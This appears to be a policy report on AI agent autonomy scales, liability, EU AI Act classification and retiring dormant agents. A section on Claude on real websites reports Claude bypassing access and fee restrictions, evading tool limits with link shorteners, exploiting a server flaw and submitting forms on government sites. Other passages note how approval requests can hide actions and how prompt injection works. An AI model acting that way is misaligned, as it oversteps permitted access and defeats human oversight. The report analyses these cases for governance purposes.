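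Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is meant to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It borrows from Britain's law on self-driving cars. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside systems. Users bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers bear more at level 5. Interface thinks courts might hold someone liable at level 5 without proof of carelessness.

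The brief is inconsistent about who is responsible at level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to move towards developers at that level, but in its main text users are "in charge" up to and including level 3. Suppose the research agent is at level 3 and copies a licensed database into its report, and the database's owner sues. The claim would fall mainly on the user according to the main text, but the developer might share it according to the summary.

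Agents also differ from cars in that the user can often change the level of autonomy. If less control always meant less liability, a user could reduce her liability by switching approvals off. Interface recognises this problem and argues that users should remain responsible for taking care when they choose and oversee an agent. That is sensible, but it means a court couldn't assign liability from the level alone.

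*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., July 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system two scores, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for the autonomy the company allows (A1 to A5). Capability sets the upper limit, so a C4 system can have at most A4 permission. Reviewers can set permission below that limit after considering the possible harm, whether it is reversible and who would be accountable. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

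Their example of a C4 request is "build a market analysis report", which is close to what the research agent does. One of ExxonMobil's C4 systems finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. The company limits it to A3, with a person supervising, because an unchecked job could corrupt other data. Each agent inside that system is only C3, so scoring them separately would underestimate the whole system.

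A second system answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. It can carry out tasks at C3, but the company only lets it give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well. These examples show that a large company can use the two scores to make decisions. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether those decisions prevented any errors.

The table below gives one reasonable placement of the research agent on all four scales.

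| Arrangement | User's role | Unsupervised tasks | Liability | Capability and permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user plans and calls on the agent for help | Level 1 | A.2 | Level 2 or 3 | C4, allowed A1 |
| The agent works alone but asks for passwords and approvals | Level 4 | A.3 | Level 4 | C4, allowed A3 |
| The agent works alone and the user has only an off-switch | Level 5 | A.4 or A.5 | Level 5 | C4, allowed A4 |

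The same software spans the whole first scale, but its capability score never changes. The scales also differ on the last row. When the user has only an off-switch, the agent is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but ExxonMobil reserves its highest permission for systems that can run entire operations. Feng and colleagues' scale shows most clearly what a user will have to do. ExxonMobil's two scores seem better for an inventory of risky systems, because they also show what the agent could do if someone relaxed its permissions.

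### The line between approver and observer

A level 4 agent must wait for its user before some actions, unlike a level 5 agent, but in practice this difference can disappear. The user of a level 4 agent may specify in advance which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential. If the research agent encounters no login screen and treats no action as consequential, it could finish with almost no input from its user.

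Requiring a user's approval may also make little difference to the risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single click from its user to do so. A safety test that checks only whether an agent succeeds alone would rate the second as safer, although the two pose similar risks.

Some common arrangements fit neither the approver level (level 4) nor the observer level (level 5). Claude Code, an agent for programmers, asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its user therefore approves far more than a level 4 approver does. If she turns on automatic approval, the agent doesn't wait for her approval, but she can still interrupt and redirect it, which an observer cannot do. She is then a human on the loop, a role that has no separate level on the five-level scale.

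Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by classifying actions instead of whole agents. An agent that can edit files freely but needs approval to send an email is autonomous for the first action and semi-autonomous for the second. Regulators would also need to specify that the approver must be a person, because Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another AI. If one agent asks a second to make a purchase and then approves the payment, the second could count as level 4 even though no human has seen the payment.

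### How people supervise agents in use

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on its models.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

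Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is measured per turn. If experienced users also give Claude longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, so they could interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of what Claude does. The study also doesn't show how often interruptions prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context.

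Most unattended runs were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it depended on users' trust and choice of tasks as well as the models' capability. Agents have improved greatly since then, so typical runs may now be longer.

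Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude sought approval or confirmation for an action in only 11% of these stops. In the largest group, 35%, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is closer to consulting the user than to seeking approval.

For agents that customers had built, Anthropic could examine only individual actions, and had Claude classify nearly a million of them. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where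 people can test the results before using them.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells these agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its data support part of the argument. A rule covering only irreversible actions would have applied to about 8,000 of the million actions in the sample. The case for leaving everything else to monitoring is weaker in fields such as medicine, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

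### When approval becomes nominal

Approval is nominal when the person would have approved anything the agent proposed. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. Like the physicians' agreement rate in Utah, this figure doesn't show how many bad requests people approved.

The design of the request matters as much as the user's attention. An agent may ask to run a script it has just written and show the user only one line with the script's name, even though the script has 300 lines and deletes a folder near the end. The user can read the request carefully and still not know what she has approved. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

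Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate program called a classifier reviews each action for signs of danger, such as mass deletion of files. Anthropic presents it as a compromise between asking about everything and skipping permission checks. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant requests for permission, because people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely. But he pointed out that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads.

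Auto mode makes the agent autonomous for every action that the classifier allows, because no person approves those actions. Auto mode may well catch more dangerous commands than a tired person does, but a company that replaces human approval with a classifier should change the agent's label even if the change makes the agent safer.

### Claude on real websites

All of these scales assume that an agent stops where its developer or user wants it to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did not stop there. In some, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive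 form on a real website.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

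The access-token cases closely resemble a situation in Feng and colleagues' example, where a level 4 agent needs a key to use an analysis tool. The agent asks the user for the key and changes the analysis if she doesn't provide one. In the access-token cases, Claude reached the restricted data anyway. If a level 4 agent did that, its user would never receive a request she could refuse. The level 4 label would still describe the agent's design correctly, but not its behaviour when approval mattered.

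These cases are limited evidence because Anthropic didn't assign autonomy levels to the runs, and some tests may have had no user to ask. The company says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The cases also don't show how often Claude ignores a restriction. But they show that it sometimes does, which is enough to make a certificate based only on a developer's design unreliable.

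Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In Feng and colleagues' terms, this reduced Claude's agency without changing its autonomy. Removing a tool doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Partial limits are less reliable, as the link-shortening cases show.

### Several dimensions or one level

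Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories do not fit systems whose role changes during use. They propose continuously tracking decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention) and accountability (who is responsible for the outcome).

The research agent's decision authority can grow while its process autonomy stays the same. Suppose a finance team reads the agent's reports critically for six months, then starts copying the figures straight into forecasts. The agent runs exactly as before, but it has more decision authority because its figures now determine the forecasts. A user-role scale would not show this change, because the team still gives the agent the same instructions and approvals.

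Engin and Hand want regulators to watch for thresholds at which oversight should change. One is reached when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, and another when a system that gave recommendations starts making decisions in practice. A hospital could watch for the second by measuring how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. As with Utah's agreement rates, a change in the override rate could have several causes, so the hospital would still need to investigate.

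Engin and Hand think AI systems should still be sorted into categories, with cut-offs that regulators can move. The categories would work like those for body mass index, which doctors calculate from continuous measurements of height and weight, using cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Engin and Hand acknowledge that moving the cut-offs too often would confuse everyone, and that there is no standard way yet to measure the three dimensions.

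That second problem is serious because people in Aiken's experiment often disagreed about a single autonomy label with only three or four options, and they might disagree more about three shifting scores. Zheng and colleagues argue for simple levels because lawyers and risk managers have to apply them, as well as engineers. If a framework is too complicated, staff may use it inconsistently or ignore it. A company also needs to know before launch which rules will apply to its product.

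The two approaches can work together, as Engin and Hand propose. A simple label could determine an agent's legal duties, while a few measurements, such as the override rate and the share of actions that run without approval, could trigger a new review. Regulators would need to choose measurements that companies already record, or the dimensions would mostly go unmeasured.

### What governments ask for and developers disclose

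Governments have mostly issued voluntary guidance on agents, without adopting any of these scales. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework treats autonomy as one of several factors that affect risk, along with an agent's access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse its actions. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check that human oversight still works.

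In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers security, ways for agents from different companies to work together, and ways for an agent to prove its identity and what it is authorized to do. Such standards would make permissions easier to enforce and audit, but they would not define how much autonomy is acceptable. NIST does not appear to have published an official autonomy scale for agents as of early December.

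Without such rules, outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which used Feng and colleagues' levels, examined 30 products. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. It rated 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

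Some developers had published tests of the underlying model instead. Those tests can reveal dangerous capabilities, but the agent's level also depends on the tools, permissions and approval settings the developer adds later. The index found that business platforms often have two levels for this reason. An employee who sets up an agent works with it at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent may then run at levels 3 to 5, sometimes triggered by an incoming email or another event.

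## The EU AI Act: autonomy as a threshold, and AI as a component

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses autonomy to help decide whether software counts as an AI system. The system's risk class then depends mainly on the use intended by its provider (the company that puts it on the market). Switching off approvals therefore usually leaves the risk class unchanged, although it moves a system up a level on the scales for agents.

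Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A system may learn after deployment, but it doesn't have to. The Act doesn't provide a scale for the "varying levels" of autonomy.

The EU AI Act sets a low threshold for autonomy. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs only "some degree of independence" from people, which rules out software that someone operates entirely by hand. A program still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as it works out the output itself. Caster, the drug-interaction tool in Aiken's experiment, meets the threshold even though scientists evaluate every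 prediction it makes, and so does a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

### What falls outside the definition

Most of the software that the European Commission excludes fails the test of inference, not autonomy.

| Software | AI system? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A database search for last month's customers | No | It follows fixed instructions |
| A dashboard of sales by region | No | It presents data and recommends nothing |
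| A chess program that searches moves using hand-written rules | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| A forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule can do the same |
| A spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learned patterns from examples |
| An early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |

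The chess program can play a whole game without help, so it is more autonomous than Caster, yet it falls outside the Act. Its exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, because the Commission lists search among the AI techniques and a chess program of this kind is a textbook example of search. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that software is too basic to count, but this describes the software's history, not how it works. Companies whose software is near the line can't rely heavily on these examples, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

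Crossing the threshold often has no consequences. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

### Use decides the class

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or are themselves regulated products, if the product needs an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose is on a closed list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

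The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under the Annex III list. The Commission reasons that adding a human reviewer can't take a system off the list because it doesn't change what the system is for.

The provider assigns the class, and national authorities can check it later and impose fines if the provider chose the wrong class to avoid its duties. General-purpose products are hard to classify because their users choose the purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. The European Commission's draft answer depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider advertises it as useful for almost anything and doesn't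 consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the product sorting job applicants.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

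- For the uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- For regulated products and their safety components, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before those dates get separate treatment.

### One recruitment tool in four versions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the Annex III list but doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must do at least one of four things:

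- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into a standard format
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work.

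Suppose a hospital group is buying a tool for hiring nurses, and the provider offers four versions. The classes below follow similar examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page.

| Version | What the tool does | What people do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files CVs in a searchable database, acknowledges applications and schedules interviews | Choose whom to interview | Exempt |
| 2 | Checks each nurse's registration and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Follow up on problems | Exempt |
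| 3 | Scores each applicant out of 100 | Read every file and decide | High-risk |
| 4 | Scores applicants and rejects everyone below 40 | Read the remaining files | High-risk |

Version 1 sends messages without human approval, so it is autonomous for that action, but it is exempt. Version 3 only gives advice, yet it is high-risk. The legal class changes between versions 2 and 3, when the tool starts evaluating applicants. Autonomy increases between versions 3 and 4, when the tool starts rejecting applicants by itself, but the class stays the same.

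In its draft, the European Commission rejects an argument that the provider of version 3 might make, that scoring is only preparatory because a recruiter makes the decision. General information, such as a list of relevant legal provisions, can be preparatory, but a recommendation on a particular case plays a decisive role in the decision. Scoring applicants would also normally be profiling, which rules out the exemption however carefully the recruiter reviews them.

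This rule seems right for hiring. A recruiter with 600 applications may open only the thirty with the highest scores, just as the bank clerk saw only the fifty most suspicious accounts. The drawback is that a provider can't get a lighter classification by designing a review that works.

Human involvement can still count as evidence of how limited a task is. The Commission exempts a checker similar to version 2 because it doesn't filter candidates and because staff follow up on any problem. If version 2 instead dropped every applicant whose registration it couldn't confirm, without telling anyone, it would still make the same check against the same register. But because it would filter candidates with no person following up, it would probably lose the exemption and so change class.

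A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into modules, because the Commission treats modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The scheduler in version 1 could remain exempt alongside a scoring module if the two were separable, but it would lose the exemption if it offered interviews only to the highest scorers.

Providers that use the exemption must write down their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

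### Oversight must match autonomy

Autonomy matters again once a system is high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation using the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require them to approve every output, so a human on the loop can be enough.

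For version 3 of the recruitment tool, the provider might show the recruiter the reasons for each score and hide the score until the recruiter has read the file. Neither measure would help an applicant whom version 4 had rejected, because no recruiter would open the applicant's file. The hospital would need a different safeguard, such as a person who reads a random sample of rejections every day and can reinstate applicants.

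Article 14 doesn't define levels of autonomy, so the provider has to judge how much more oversight version 4 needs. Two providers could easily reach different answers, as people did in Aiken's experiment. Detailed standards might reduce these differences, but their delay is one reason for the postponement.

Version 4 also raises a problem under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect someone if they are "based solely on automated processing". European law therefore distinguishes between recommending and deciding, but in the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

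### Models inside systems

"Infrastructure component" can mean either a part inside another AI system, such as the language model in the recruitment tool, or AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. These are unrelated properties, and the Act treats them differently.

The Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so providers need to know where a model ends and the system around it begins. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most of the definitions in standards and regulations derive from the OECD's, which became more confusing as the OECD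 revised them.

Sun and colleagues propose definitions of "model" and "system" that engineers can apply to today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and its architecture (how its calculations are arranged). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

Suppose a start-up builds the recruitment tool by licensing a language model, writing instructions for it, and adding an upload page and a database. The tool then gives low scores to nurses who took time off to raise children. If the start-up instructed the model to favour unbroken employment, the fault is in the system. If the low scores persist whatever the instructions are, the fault is probably in the trained parameters, and so in the model. If the start-up had retrained the model on the hospital's past hiring decisions, it would have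 changed the model itself.

The definition helps identify who can fix a fault, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The start-up chose the model and should have tested it on nurses with career breaks, wherever the fault began.

Sun and colleagues describe real disputes of this kind. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts they had added had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

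### What component suppliers owe

The Act assigns risk classes only to AI systems, so a model by itself has none. Its supplier can still have duties when another company builds the model into a high-risk system. Under Article 25(4), the supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The rule also applies to suppliers of tools, services and other components. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

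The European Union strengthened this rule in the Digital Omnibus by naming AI models and making breaches punishable by fines. The start-up could therefore insist that its agreement with the model's developer cover known weaknesses and access for testing. A small company may still find it hard to negotiate with a large laboratory, but it can now cite a legal duty.

A customer can also become a provider. If the hospital bought a general chatbot for drafting letters but used it to rank nurses, it would take on the provider's duties because it had changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for tests, unless it had clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

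That exception gives providers a reason to prohibit high-risk uses. A prohibition that the provider's own marketing contradicts shouldn't be enough to qualify for the exception, because under the draft guidelines such a prohibition doesn't count in determining a system's intended purpose. But the guidelines were written for classification, and nobody has yet tested whether the same reasoning applies to the duty to help.

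### AI that helps to run a power grid

AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this condition a "narrow gateway".

The European Union revised the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of things such as efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't qualify. But a new Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

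Suppose a grid company uses a model to forecast a region's electricity demand every 15 minutes. At 5:30 p.m. on a cold day, the model forecasts 800 megawatts for 6:00 p.m., but actual demand will be 1,000.

At first the model only advises. A controller sees the forecast, remembers that demand was 980 megawatts at the same time yesterday, and orders extra generation. This version is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's draft gives several similar examples, including a system that forecasts demand while other equipment handles the core safety functions. Another system warns of possible outages, and the Commission regards it as lower-risk partly because it doesn't act by itself and only gives the control centre more options.

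The company then connects the forecast to a program that schedules generation automatically. The program arranges 800 megawatts plus a reserve of 50, so at six o'clock the region is 150 megawatts short. If neighbouring regions can cover the gap, the mistake costs money. If they can't, protective equipment may cut power to whole districts, including to people who rely on medical devices at home.

The forecasting model is the same in both versions, but the European Commission states in its definition guidelines that recommendations become decisions when they are "automatically applied". That doesn't make the model a safety component, because its purpose is still to match supply to demand and the Act's exclusion specifically mentions automation. Its class now depends on whether a failure would endanger people. The company could argue that it wouldn't, because reserves and protective equipment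 work independently of the forecast. If those couldn't deal with a large error in time, the automatic version would be a safety component and therefore high-risk.

The company should at least repeat its assessment, because that assessment relied partly on the controller to prevent harm from a bad forecast. If the developer had sold the model only for advice, and the automatic connection made it high-risk, the grid company would become the provider.

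The Commission draws a similar boundary in its road traffic examples. A system that adjusts traffic lights by itself directly affects safety, while a platform that only analyses traffic flow does not. Removing the person can therefore matter more for infrastructure than for recruitment, because a wrong output can then have physical effects.

In one of its examples, the Commission leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision. It accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and interrupt supply, but says there is no "direct link" to harm. The Commission drafted the example before the EU adopted Article 6(1b) in July. The example now looks less secure, because the new article doesn't mention a direct link.

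### Montana's test is control

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, mostly restricts the state's power to limit people's lawful use of computers. One section covers critical infrastructure that a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls in whole or in part. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

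A test based on control is closer to measuring autonomy than the EU's test is. The advisory forecast arguably controls nothing, since the controller can ignore it. The automatic version controls generation at least in part, so the section would apply if the model counted as "critical" under the Act's definition. The grid company wouldn't need to show that a failure could hurt anyone.

Montana requires much less than the EU. A deployer may write its policy after the system is running, whereas an EU provider must meet the requirements before selling a high-risk system. The enacted section also doesn't require operators to be able to switch the AI off and return to manual control, which would be the most useful precaution on the evening of the bad forecast.

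### Does a law based on use miss agents?

An agent can do serious damage even if its purpose isn't listed in Annex III. The research agent that wrote a report on the American economy could run for days using a company's passwords and payment accounts, with a person only observing, and economic research still wouldn't be a listed use. Ranking five job applicants would be, even if a user checked every sentence. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, the risk came from what it could reach and whether it respected limits. Annex III doesn't measure either, because it lists purposes.

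The European Commission partly answers this objection in its draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026. The Commission would assess agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" as a whole. For example, one agent might extract nurses' qualifications, another compare them with the job description, and a third send invitations to the closest matches. The provider couldn't claim that each agent performs only a narrow task, because together they choose who gets an interview. The rule is sensible, but it helps only when the agents share a listed purpose.

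Under the draft rule on broad marketing, more agents would be high-risk. An agent sold for "any office task" would probably qualify unless its provider consistently excluded the listed uses. But the rule depends on how many uses a product has, not on its autonomy. It would cover a broadly marketed chatbot that only drafts text as well as an agent that can send money, but not a highly autonomous agent sold for one unlisted purpose.

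The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, and it must review the list every year. Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. However, any new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could add a particular kind of agent in employment or education, but adding every agent that makes payments without approval would require amending the Act.

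Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and a model's autonomy and access to tools are among the criteria for deciding whether it poses "systemic risk". The duties under these rules fall on the model's developer, who may not know what permissions a customer will later give an agent. The objection therefore seems largely right for agents outside the listed uses. It is weaker for decisions about people, since an unfair score can keep a nurse from getting an interview whether or not a recruiter makes the final decision.

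## Dormant systems: agents nobody is using

An agent usually keeps its permissions when people stop using it. Suppose a sales manager builds a chatbot that looks up customers in Salesforce, her company's customer database. She connects it with an administrator's key (a long password that one program uses to log in to another) and shares it with the whole sales department. A year later she has left the company, and nobody has ever sent the chatbot a message. The key still works, and anyone in the department can open the chatbot and give it instructions.

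Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used, although their access remained active. An agentic chatbot is one that someone has connected to a company's systems or data. Token Security sells software for finding and controlling agents. It describes its sample only as "customer environments" and does not give the number of customers, the number of chatbots or the dates.

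The figure also covers only chatbots. Local agents, which run on employees' own computers, made up 68.6% of the agents that Token Security found. If both figures come from the same customers, unused chatbots were at most about a fifth of all the agents. The count also includes unused chatbots built just the day before, so a company whose staff had just started experimenting could look worse than one with hundreds of abandoned agents.

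As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent count of unused company agents. The closest figures come from public networks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 170,000 entries in a registry on three blockchains that lets agents find each other. About a quarter of the entries had no link to a file describing the agent. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid file and at least one working address for the agent. Many entries were placeholders that may never have had an agent.

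*Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of 53,809 agents that had been active enough to study, 92.7% had stopped by the end of data collection. But the study counted any agent that had been silent for three days as stopped, even though it could have been active elsewhere. Both studies suggest that people start many more agents than they keep using, which makes Token Security's figure more believable. Neither measured whether the inactive agents could still log in to anything.

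### Why an unused agent is still a risk

An idle agent makes no mistakes, but a thief can still use its credentials. Someone who finds a chatbot's Salesforce key can use it without starting the chatbot, bypassing any approval step inside it. Token Security found that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys stored in the chatbot's settings. The usual alternative is OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access and withdraw it later.

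Employees can also gain access they were never meant to have. According to Token Security, 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation, and 41% of those with external tools could change data as well as read it. A salesman who isn't allowed to delete customer records might be able to get a forgotten chatbot to delete them.

Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, compares unused agents to forgotten service accounts, which are logins for programs instead of people. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, he argues that agents are harder to spot because the login sits behind what looks like a helpful assistant and business staff often create agents without the security team. His explanation is plausible, though he has a product to sell.

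Any activity on an unused login is suspicious, which makes the login easier to guard if the company knows which logins are unused. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Although 68% were confident that they could see their organisation's agents, 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

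Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the survey isn't independent support for the 65.4% figure. About 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent, but the headline results don't separate unused agents from active ones. The risk from unused agents is easy to explain, but there is little public evidence of how much harm it has caused.

### What decommissioning has to revoke

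Decommissioning means permanently taking an agent out of use, along with everything that lets it act. *Credentials Residue* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, estimates that deleting an agent's code removes "maybe a fifth of what it created". The fraction looks like a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because deleting the code leaves the agent's connections to other systems intact. For example, its login may lead to a service account, which holds a key to a database, which feeds another program.

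To retire the sales chatbot properly, the company would have to:

- cancel the key inside Salesforce, because deleting the chatbot's copy leaves the key valid
- withdraw any OAuth permissions and close any service accounts that someone created for the chatbot
- delete its schedules and other triggers, and stop other agents from calling it
- end the sharing, and delete uploaded files that the company has no reason to keep

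The company should list the credentials before it deletes anything, since the chatbot's settings may be the only record of which keys it used. Other programs may use the same key. If the monthly sales report depends on it, cancelling the key will break the report, and an administrator who isn't sure what else will break may leave the key active. Giving each agent its own key avoids this, although the company then has more keys to track.

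Local agents are harder to retire because they often use the employee's own login. The company can't cancel that login while the employee still works there, so it has to find and remove the agent's settings and saved tokens. Token Security counted more than ten configuration files per local agent on average.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* calls the underlying habit "ephemeral project, permanent credential". A simple remedy is to make access expire. If the chatbot's key had lapsed after 90 days without use, a colleague who wanted to start the chatbot would have had to ask someone to renew the key, and that person could have asked why the chatbot needed an administrator's key.

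### Who or what can restart an inactive system

Inactive systems differ most in what it takes to start them again.

| State | Example | Who or what can restart it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off, with access intact | The sales chatbot | Anyone who can open it | Working credentials |
| Waiting for a trigger or schedule | An agent that answers customers' emails | A clock, an incoming message or another agent | Working credentials and permission to act at once |
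| Retired, with the model stored | Last year's version of a shop's recommender | Staff who can reach the stored copy and run it | The model and its old settings |
| Deleted | An agent whose code, settings and model are gone | Nobody, without rebuilding it | Credentials that nobody revoked |

An agent that is waiting for an email will start work without further human approval when one arrives, and the sender may be a stranger. Token Security notes that agents built into a company's services often start in response to events or schedules and have no human approval step unless the company adds one.

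Agents can also restart after a pause. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on cloud servers and devices, includes a small test in which two agents received no commands for two hours. Each then completed a new job that included reading a file and checking the settings of a simulated Android phone. The two agents took one second and eight seconds longer than they had before the pause. Because each agent did only one job before the pause and one after, the test shows little except that idle agents can stay available. The caller had to renew its authentication before each job, which is a useful safeguard for an agent that has been idle for months.

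Restarting a stored model takes more deliberate effort, because someone has to load it onto a computer and reconnect it to tools. But if they restore the whole system from a backup, its old permissions may return too. A deleted agent isn't dormant, since nobody can start it without rebuilding it. However, many company agents consist of instructions and tools built around a model rented from a developer, who still has the model after the agent is deleted. Anyone who kept the instructions might rebuild the agent in an afternoon, and any access key that nobody cancelled would still work.

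### A scale that scores idle agents

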